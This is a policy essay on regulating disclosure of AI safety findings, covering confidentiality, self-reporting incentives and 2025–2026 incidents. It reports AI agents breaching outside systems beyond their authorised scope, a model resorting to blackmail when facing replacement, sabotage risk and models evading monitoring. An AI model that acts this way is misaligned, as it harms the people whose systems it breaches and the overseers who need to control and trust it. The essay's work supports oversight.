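Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. This covers trade secrets, source code, public security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission promises to protect what it learns from supervising general-purpose models in line with this article. *Recital 167* gives the official reason for confidentiality as helping European and national authorities cooperate,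 and doesn't mention making companies more willing to share information.

For developers, the protection has gaps. Article 78 restricts who can see the information, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from using it to fine the company that supplied it. Under a separate EU law, anyone can ask for Commission documents. That law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, but they don't apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

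Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, has the opposite worry. He argues that a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and that the regulator may then have to litigate before it sees the material. He would give companies 30 days to justify such a claim, after which officials could examine the material in a secure facility. He also cites a February 2025 case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a credit-scoring company. The court held that trade secrecy is not a blanket reason to refuse access and that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests.

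Gauci's objection is weaker for general-purpose models, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a formal request. Even so, a 30-day argument over trade secrets would last longer than the three weeks between the biology result and the launch in the earlier example. His most useful point is the distinction between public and confidential disclosure. A trade secret justifies keeping a document from competitors, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from an official who is legally bound to protect it.

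American bank supervision has stronger protections. Examination reports and ratings belong to the regulator, and a bank generally can't publish its own. Freedom-of-information law exempts them from disclosure, and courts recognise a privilege for supervisors' opinions, although a judge can override it for good cause. A bank can also give its supervisor documents covered by lawyer-client privilege without losing that privilege against anyone else.

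An AI law should copy the rule that a company can show privileged material to a regulator without losing the privilege against others. After a serious incident, a developer's lawyers often direct the internal investigation, which can make its results privileged. Without such a rule, they may advise the company not to show officials the results, because people suing the company could argue that sharing them waived the privilege.

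### Limits on how officials use the information

Confidentiality doesn't help much if a developer mainly fears the regulator. A use limit prevents officials from using a developer's voluntary disclosures as evidence against it. The developer can then raise a problem before it knows whether it has broken the law, and the regulator hears about problems it might never have found.

A company could abuse a limit on how regulators use its reports by reporting a breach just before officials discover it and then claiming immunity. The limit should therefore protect the report without excusing the breach. If an employee or customer separately tells the regulator about the same breach, the regulator should still be able to act on that information.

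Evidence that officials found only because of the report is harder to deal with. If they can use it, the promise is worth little. If they can't, the company may later claim that everything they found came from its report. The regulator would need to keep a dated record of what it already knew and how it learned the rest.

### Confidential reporting in American aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had narrowly missed it. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

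The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and handed the reports to NASA that August. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, says the FAA had recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. NASA has the expertise to understand the reports but no power to suspend a pilot's licence.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report safety problems to NASA, including their own mistakes. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It date-stamps the slip with the reporter's name and returns it without keeping a copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and it can't use them, or information derived from them, in enforcement.

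If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

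The stamped slip serves as that proof. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, with the names attached. The scheme therefore protects people who report honest mistakes that caused no harm, which officials would otherwise be least likely to hear about.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month when it began and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A later issue of *CALLBACK*, the programme's newsletter, gives a rate of more than 10,000 reports a month and a total of over 2.3 million. NASA screens reports for urgent hazards and alerts whoever can fix them. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) reports that officials expected about 243 alerts that year, or roughly one for every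 440 reports. Less than 20% of reports enter the programme's database, according to the FAA.

These numbers suggest that people trust NASA with their mistakes, and the FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality. But some people presumably report mainly to get the stamped slip, and the number of reports also depends on how many aircraft are flying. NASA (2021) counted 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry. The report counts also don't show how much safer flying has become. In 2004 the US government's audit office found that neither agency had a formal national programme to measure whether the scheme worked.

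An AI version of aviation's safety reporting system could have a technical body such as CAISI receive the reports while a different agency imposed the penalties. But anonymity would be much harder to achieve than it is for pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands. Only about five companies could submit a report about a flaw in an unreleased frontier model, and a regulator could probably guess which one had. Developers' protection would therefore have to come from the limit on how the reports can be used.

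The FAA has a separate scheme for companies, under which an airline that promptly reports and fixes an inadvertent breach can usually avoid a fine. In 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. By the FAA's count, it flew them on another 1,451 flights before inspecting them, and the FAA supervisor responsible for the airline allowed this. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors had complained to Congress. An AI regulator should protect a developer that reports a problem only if the developer contains the danger immediately, for example by disconnecting an agent that escaped its restrictions.

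### Lower penalties for self-reporting

If a breach is too serious for full immunity, the regulator can still reduce the penalty for a developer that reports it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting. The government saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

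#### When reporting pays

As an illustration, suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion finds evidence that it has broken the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or F = €600 million. Fixing the problem would delay a release, at a cost of D = €200 million.

If the developer reports, it pays no fine but accepts the delay. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the regulator finds out, in which case it faces both the fine and the delay. With p as the chance of detection:

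Cost of reporting = D = €200 million

Expected cost of silence = p(F + D) = p × €800 million

Reporting is cheaper when p exceeds D ÷ (F + D), which is 25% here. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence if detected | Reporting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €200 million | €800 million | 25% |
| Delay costs €50 million | €50 million | €650 million | 8% |
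| Delay costs €400 million | €400 million | €1 billion | 40% |
| Likely fine is only €60 million | €200 million | €260 million | 77% |
| Developer pays half the fine after reporting | €500 million | €800 million | 63% |
| Detection leads to a withdrawal costing €600 million instead of the delay | €200 million | €1.2 billion | 17% |

In the starting case, better detection can raise a developer's chance of being caught above the 25% threshold, though the threshold itself stays the same. At a 10% chance of detection, silence costs an average of €80 million, so the developer saves €120 million by keeping quiet. At 30%, silence costs an average of €240 million, so the developer saves €40 million by reporting.

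The row with the €60 million fine is probably the most important. Regulators rarely impose the legal maximum, so a developer's lawyers will estimate the likely fine. A regulator known for small fines has little to offer a company in return for reporting.

Waiving the whole fine might also make developers less careful to obey the law, since they could always confess without being fined. Kaplow and Shavell propose charging self-reporters about as much as they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the chance of detection is 40%, silence costs €320 million on average. The regulator could fine a self-reporting developer just under €120 million on top of the €200 million cost of delay, and reporting would still be slightly cheaper.

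At a 10% chance of detection, however, even a zero fine isn't enough, because the developer still expects to lose more from the delay than from staying silent. The regulator then has to improve detection or make the delay less costly, for example by promising a decision within a week or allowing a release without the dangerous feature. It can't remove the delay altogether, since the point of reporting a dangerous model is often to hold it back until someone fixes it.

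The calculation also assumes that the developer has broken the law. Many adverse findings, such as a surprising test score the developer is still trying to understand, aren't violations. In those cases there is no fine to reduce, and the developer mainly wants a regulator who won't overreact.

Cartel enforcement shows how much the risk of detection affects a firm's willingness to disclose. Competition authorities offer full immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. After the US Justice Department made its offer more generous and predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. This works largely because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer with a bad test result usually has no partner who might confess first, but an employee or outside evaluator who could disclose it creates some of the same pressure.

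#### The EPA's audit policy

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own environmental violations. This audit policy is separate from the 1991 chemical audit described earlier. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. The EPA also loosely assures companies that it won't refer them for prosecution if they report voluntarily. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.

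Companies seem to report mainly when they expect someone to catch them. In earlier research that Toffel and Short cite, facilities were more likely to disclose after an inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for scrutiny. Not every study has found that inspections have this effect, but the effect fits the calculation above.

The policy has been less successful at bringing out serious violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically relatively minor, and more likely to concern a missing report than illegal emissions. This may be partly because the policy excludes the worst cases, but serious problems also usually cost more to fix, which makes companies less willing to report them. An AI regulator that offered similar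 terms might receive many late documents but never learn of a serious finding such as the biology result.

Toffel and Short also asked whether companies that report their own violations comply better afterward. In the 2007 draft, which looked at air pollution law, facilities that disclosed violations later had better compliance records, and regulators paid them less attention. The better records are hard to interpret, because a facility with fewer inspections will tend to have fewer recorded violations even if its conduct hasn't changed.

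A later working paper by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, measured abnormal events that released toxic pollution, an outcome that depends less on inspectors. Facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer of these events on average, but the paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities that already had clean records, and none at those with worse records. The abstract of the journal version (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports better compliance and environmental performance among self-reporters overall, and concludes that they had earned the lighter enforcement they received.

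This evidence doesn't prove that self-reporting caused the improvement. A company that has just hired a good environmental manager might both report old violations and prevent new ones. The cause matters less to a regulator deciding where to send its inspectors, because self-reporting can be a useful sign of good management either way. The working paper suggests that self-reporting is a reliable sign only for companies that already have a good record.

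### Lighter scrutiny for following an agreed code

The European Commission also offers lighter scrutiny to companies that follow the Code of Practice. Under its guidelines, it will focus enforcement on checking that they comply with the Code. It may also treat commitments they have carried out as a reason to reduce a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the parts of the Act that chapter covers. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter in 2025.

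For a developer, the main benefit of signing the Code is knowing which questions to expect. The European Commission also advertises a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and signatories can coordinate how they apply the Code through a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The AI Office gets detailed commitments to check, so its small staff can spend less time working out how each company complies.

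This arrangement rewards companies for following the Code, but a company can follow the Code without being open about bad news. A signatory could complete every required document and still not disclose a danger that none of them covers, while a company that refused to sign might tell the AI Office whenever a test went badly. If signing automatically brought lighter scrutiny, the less open company would receive it.

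The fine reduction could even discourage reporting. Suppose following the Code cuts the fine in the worked example by 20%, from €600 million to €480 million, whether or not the developer reports its breach. A developer that stays silent then risks a smaller fine, so the detection rate needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from 25% to 29%. The Commission should therefore reserve its largest reductions for companies that report their own breaches. The guidelines allow this because they say only that the Commission "may" take the Code into account.

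Even a trusted company should always face some scrutiny. The AI Office could send it fewer routine requests but still check some test results at random. If those results match what the company has volunteered, that is better evidence of openness than its signature.

### Graduated response

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that regulators begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a company doesn't cooperate. In its pyramid of options, most regulatory work takes place at the base, through advice and persuasion. The next levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence, with permanent loss of the licence at the top.

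Starting gently makes sense because regulators don't know in advance what kind of company they are dealing with. A company that broke a rule by accident may become resentful and secretive if the first response is a fine, while one that broke it for profit will ignore advice. Starting with advice lets the regulator find out which kind it is facing. Wills relies on the same idea when he expects open companies to earn lighter oversight.

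A developer benefits because admitting a problem leads first to a conversation with the regulator, which can limit legal action to the few companies that won't cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when there is a severe punishment in reserve, because companies then have good reason to settle matters early. The AI Office has such a punishment because it can withdraw a model from the EU market. But companies may doubt that it would remove a model that millions of Europeans use, so the lesser penalties of fines and restrictions have to be credible too.

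A company can also exploit the gradual approach by resisting each step until the last moment. A developer that gets an informal request, a written warning and then a formal deadline might release its model before any of them has an effect. Evidence that the approach works in practice is limited. Nielsen and Parker (2009), who studied Australian competition enforcement, found little sign that officials matched their response to companies' behaviour in this way.

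For AI, it would help to base protective measures on how dangerous the model is and punishment on how the company behaved. If a developer reports that its model can help an amateur make a weapon, the regulator should delay the release that day, but should not fine the developer if it has been completely honest. A developer that hid a much smaller problem might face a substantial penalty but no delay.

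### Repeated dealing

These promises are worth more if both sides expect to meet again. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to exploit the other but both do badly if both do so. The company can comply in good faith or evade the rules, while the regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter.

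The table applies the idea to disclosure, with invented payoffs. The developer's payoff comes first.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator punishes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is open | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the developer and regulator meet only once, the developer does better by withholding its findings, whether or not the regulator punishes. The regulator also does better by punishing, because a developer that discloses gives it the evidence for an easy fine. Each therefore gets a payoff of 1, though each would get 3 if the developer disclosed and the regulator didn't punish.

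Now suppose they keep meeting. The regulator stays flexible until it catches the developer withholding, then punishes everything from that point on. Withholding gets the developer 5 points instead of 3 in the current round, but if it is caught, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

Let δ be the weight the developer gives to the next round compared with this one, and p the chance that the regulator notices. The expected future loss is 2pδ ÷ (1 − δ). Openness is worthwhile for the developer if this loss is at least 2, which requires p to be at least (1 − δ) ÷ δ.

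A patient developer with δ = 0.9 will be open if the regulator catches at least 11% of withheld findings. With δ = 0.6, the regulator has to catch at least 67%. If δ is below 0.5, even certain detection isn't enough. A developer that thinks its next release will decide whether it wins the AI race may give later rounds very little weight, so a long relationship with its supervisors may fail to restrain it when the stakes are highest.

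Scholz preferred a more forgiving strategy in which the regulator becomes flexible again once the company complies. This stops one misunderstanding from ruining the relationship. But a shorter punishment is a weaker deterrent, so the regulator needs better detection or a company that gives more weight to the future.

A regulator may be tempted to break a promise of leniency. After a public scandal, politicians may demand that it fine a developer that had reported the problem months earlier. If it imposed the fine, other developers would conclude that reporting is dangerous. New officials may also feel no duty to honour their predecessors' informal promises. The regulator should therefore publish the terms of any leniency in advance, as the FAA and the EPA have done.

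### What the public loses

The public may be exposed to a danger without knowing that the developer and the regulator are discussing it. Customers don't know they have a reason to stop using the model, injured people may not know whom to sue, and voters can't judge whether officials did enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors didn't know about the findings because they were confidential.

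Without confidentiality, raw test results would often stay inside the company. This common argument for confidentiality is less convincing for information the developer already publishes or would publish under pressure. A company might stop releasing bad results and tell journalists that it has shared them with the proper authorities. Confidential reporting should therefore be in addition to whatever the developer has to publish, and a report to the regulator should never count as public disclosure.

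A regulator can offer leniency without secrecy. In the 1990s many American states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits secret, protected companies from penalties, or both. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working* lists the dispute over these laws among its controversies. The EPA opposed the secrecy laws but offered lower penalties itself. It also kept the right to recover any profit a company had made by breaking the rules, which answers part of the complaint that leniency is unfair to companies that paid to comply on time.

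A regulator can also publish the lessons without the sensitive details. NASA circulates findings from aviation reports after removing the names. An AI regulator could announce that a common type of biology filter had failed in testing, without giving the method or the developer's name. With so few developers, people might still guess which one it was, so the regulator may have to wait until every company that uses the filter has repaired it. The regulator shouldn't wait if the danger to users is immediate. Article 78 leaves the Commission free to issue warnings, and a developer should know before it shares anything that confidentiality won't prevent one.

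Ayres and Braithwaite suggested letting an independent public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies and go to court if the regulator doesn't act. For frontier AI, a few security-cleared experts from outside government and industry could fill this role. They couldn't tell the public everything they knew, but they could say that the regulator had ignored a serious finding. Developers would probably object to giving more people this access, especially people who could sue, and some would share less as a result.

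## What AI developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers had many adverse safety findings about their own models in 2025 and 2026. They published some voluntarily, and others became public only through the press. Legal reporting requirements depended on the date and on how much harm the model had done.

### What developers have to report

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set deadlines for reporting incidents. The deadlines differ, and so does how serious an incident has to be before the developer must report it.

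| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious incident that the model caused or contributed to | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition as California's |
| When the clock starts | The developer learns of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that the incident happened |
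| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Amended report optional | Amended report optional |
| What the public sees | No automatic publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

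Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers both attacks by a model and cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, doesn't trigger a report. Developers have to mention near misses only if they form a pattern connected to an actual incident.

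It is also unclear how serious a cyberattack must be before a developer has to report it. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which overrides any different definition in the Code, doesn't mention cyberattacks. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A developer whose agent broke into a company's servers, read some files and left could argue that the intrusion caused no serious harm and didn't need to be reported.

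California's threshold is much higher. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
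- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident is likely to apply when nobody is injured. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights, this part of SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft unless someone got hurt. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four categories. The 72-hour deadline in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) will rarely apply if so few incidents qualify.

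Another SB 53 requirement is better suited to adverse findings. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The biology result in the earlier example should appear in that published summary if the company treats the internal team's work as part of an official assessment, but the company could leave it out if it counts the work as informal experimentation.

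#### Which duties were in force

The EU duty to report serious incidents already applied when each incident below happened, but the Commission couldn't fine developers until August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but its start date is 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it covered none of the events below.

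OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, so its deadlines applied to them. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" under the Act itself, which sets no deadline in days.

### What happened and who revealed it

The table lists the main incidents of 2026, one from 2025 for comparison, and the test results that led OpenAI to shelve a model. Dashes mark missing dates.

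| Finding | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April 2026 | – | Before the public | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
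| Google's incident | May 2026 | – | – | September 2026 | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | By 19 October 2026 | OpenAI told the government |
| OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Before OpenAI's public statement | 16 July (the attack), late July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
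| Meta's statement | – | – | – | August 2026 | Meta |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Internal tests before 28 September 2026 | At the time of the tests | – | 28 September 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* |

Where the record gives only a month, the delays below are ranges that run from the shortest possible to the longest.

| Case | From event to developer's knowledge | From knowledge to authority | From event to public |
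|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breach in 2026 | – | – | 91–120 days |
| Google | – | – | 93–152 days |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 123 days at most |
| Hugging Face | 7 days after the attack ended | Less than 10 days | 3 days for the attack, about two weeks for OpenAI's role |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI found out four days later that its own agents had probably done it, according to its technical report on the incident. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that more than 700 agents took part. OpenAI couldn't have reported its agents' role for a week after the attack ended, because it didn't know about it.

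If the breach counted as serious, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had told them about their incidents before the public heard. The officials gave no dates, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. But the Commission did hear from the company first, which is what cooperative supervision is supposed to achieve.

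OpenAI probably had nothing to report under California's law. The breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion of damage. It could plausibly have been reportable only under the fourth category, if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 15-day deadline would then have been 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, had its law been in force.

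#### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. It deserves some credit for publishing this itself, but the timing is harder to judge without knowing when it noticed the first breach. It reported quickly if it found all three in July while reviewing old tests, but it may have missed the EU deadline by months if it knew about the first one in April.

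Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign faster. It detected the hackers in mid-September, contacted authorities while investigating over the next ten days, and published an account about two months after detecting them. That case was also easier to disclose than one in which a company's own agents are the intruders, because Anthropic could blame a foreign state's hackers and present itself as having caught them.

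#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents accessed the Australian portal on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later. Most of that delay came before OpenAI knew about the access. OpenAI then took at least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, to tell the government. By 19 October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) listed the access among incidents with OpenAI's agents.

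The EU, California and New York rules didn't require OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Reports under those rules go to the AI Office, European national authorities or state offices, even when the victim is a government outside their jurisdiction. The Australian inquiry could usefully establish which day in August OpenAI found out, because ten days spent confirming what happened would be much easier to defend than 40. Incident rules should require a developer to warn the owner of an affected system as soon as it has good reason to think its model accessed the system, even if it can't yet explain how.

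#### Google and Meta

Google confirmed its May incident in September, after a press report. Outsiders can't tell whether Google had already told a regulator in confidence. It may have judged the incident too minor to publish, or it may have hoped that nobody would find out. The public learned of the incident at least three months after it happened, and from the press rather than from Google.

Meta issued the August statement itself, but a regulator can tell little about how open a company has been from the date of a statement. The regulator would also need to know when an employee or a monitoring system first detected the problem.

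#### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the only case in the table where the adverse finding came from a test rather than an incident, so it is the closest to the biology example.

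OpenAI appears to have responded well to the finding, since it gave up a planned release. Anthropic and OpenAI have since used such decisions in their favour. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that their leaders cite the companies' voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models when calling for tighter rules.

But shelving a model also removes the main reason to tell the regulator about it. A model that is never placed on the EU market doesn't need a model report, and failing an internal test doesn't count as a serious incident. If OpenAI kept using the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, SB 53 would require it to send California a summary of that assessment. A supervisor should therefore ask for test results on shelved models too. The developer may still be using those models internally, and a competitor may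 be about to release a model with the same weakness.

### The Commission's questions

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August, although other accounts give 29 August. In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

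Press accounts differ on what these requests were about. Bot Mutiny relays a Euronews report that they concerned the Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches, and that the AI Office sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In November, Virkkunen said the August requests went to all the leading developers and asked about their safety practices in general. She said all the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

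The questions about specific incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November, 14 weeks after Commission officials had confirmed that they knew of the breaches. As Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports from a briefing in Lisbon, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- what kinds of incident had happened in Europe;
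- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still didn't have complete information. It had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, and that the problem went beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

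Her remarks are consistent with what the officials said in July, because the officials were discussing the first disclosures by two companies and she was discussing everything that had come out by November. She didn't say which cases the Commission had learned about from the press. Google's incident is an obvious candidate, but the Commission may already have known about it.

It is more worrying that the Commission had to ask how many incidents had occurred. A supervisor with a dedicated team at each developer would keep a running list of incidents and compare it with the company's logs every month. The AI Office seems to have been working from separate incident reports, each of which could be accurate without showing how many others existed.

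On 24 November, when Uuk described the exchange, the Commission was still gathering information from the labs, and no answer to its questions had been published. Virkkunen said that the AI Office could open investigations, but that requests for information were always the first step.

Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories ask the Commission to follow up its requests by evaluating the models and, if necessary, fining developers and removing models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They claim that AI systems had attacked European IT systems,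 but the Commission was still trying to establish whether this had happened.

#### Does the AI Act cover tests?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all, so the AI Office may have to argue about its powers before it can use them.

The companies could argue that Article 2(8) applies, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and several of the breaches happened during tests. If it does apply, a developer might have no obligations to the AI Office when an unreleased model escapes from a test and attacks someone.

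There are also good arguments against applying the exclusion. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is operating in those conditions, even if nobody intended it to. The exclusion is also weaker for a model that is already on sale. The Code commits its signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission listed loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks the rules cover.

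A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a cautious developer would report, and the Commission has tried to make reporting less risky. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this to European data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach to the regulator doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that the principle has yet to be proven in practice.

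### Bad results that developers published

Developers have also published many unfavorable results about their models, mostly in system cards, the public reports on testing that accompany new models. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Anthropic also published advice from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, not to release an early version of the model. Anthropic then trained the model further before launch.

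The same document reported a result similar to the biology example. In a small trial, participants who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 model showed that o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. A month later, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, OpenAI admitted, though no law required it to, that it had overruled some expert testers who said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. It had released the update because its other tests looked good.

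Anthropic has also published risk reports, which go beyond test scores to assess how dangerous a model is overall. In its 2025 pilot report, it concluded that the risk of its models sabotaging the company's own work was very low but not negligible. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

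These publications show that developers disclose some findings that count against them. A company that only wanted to look safe would have left out the blackmail scenario, which was reported around the world.

However, publishing some of these results hurts a developer less than it might seem, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also impressive. Virkkunen told dpa that industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be part of the marketing, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. OpenAI's admission about its testers is stronger evidence of openness, because it made the company look careless without making its model look powerful.

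System cards also appear after the developer has decided to release the model, which is too late for a regulator to influence that decision. They show that a company will publish adverse results it considers acceptable, but they are weaker evidence that it would publish results that might have stopped a launch.

Some developers published safety reports only after their models were in use. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card about six weeks later. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether either company had found a bad result, though the delays don't prove that either was hiding one. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish this kind of report no later than the release.

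### Why nobody can count the hidden findings

The tables above include only findings that somebody disclosed, so they don't establish that developers usually tell the authorities within a few weeks. Researchers eventually got fuller lists of findings from the chemical and drug industries, through a penalty deal and a regulator's files, but no such list exists yet for AI.

For the same reason, the known disclosure delays are probably shorter than the true ones. Google's incident became public after three to five months. If another incident from May 2026 were still secret in December, its delay would already be six months or more, but nobody could include it in an average.

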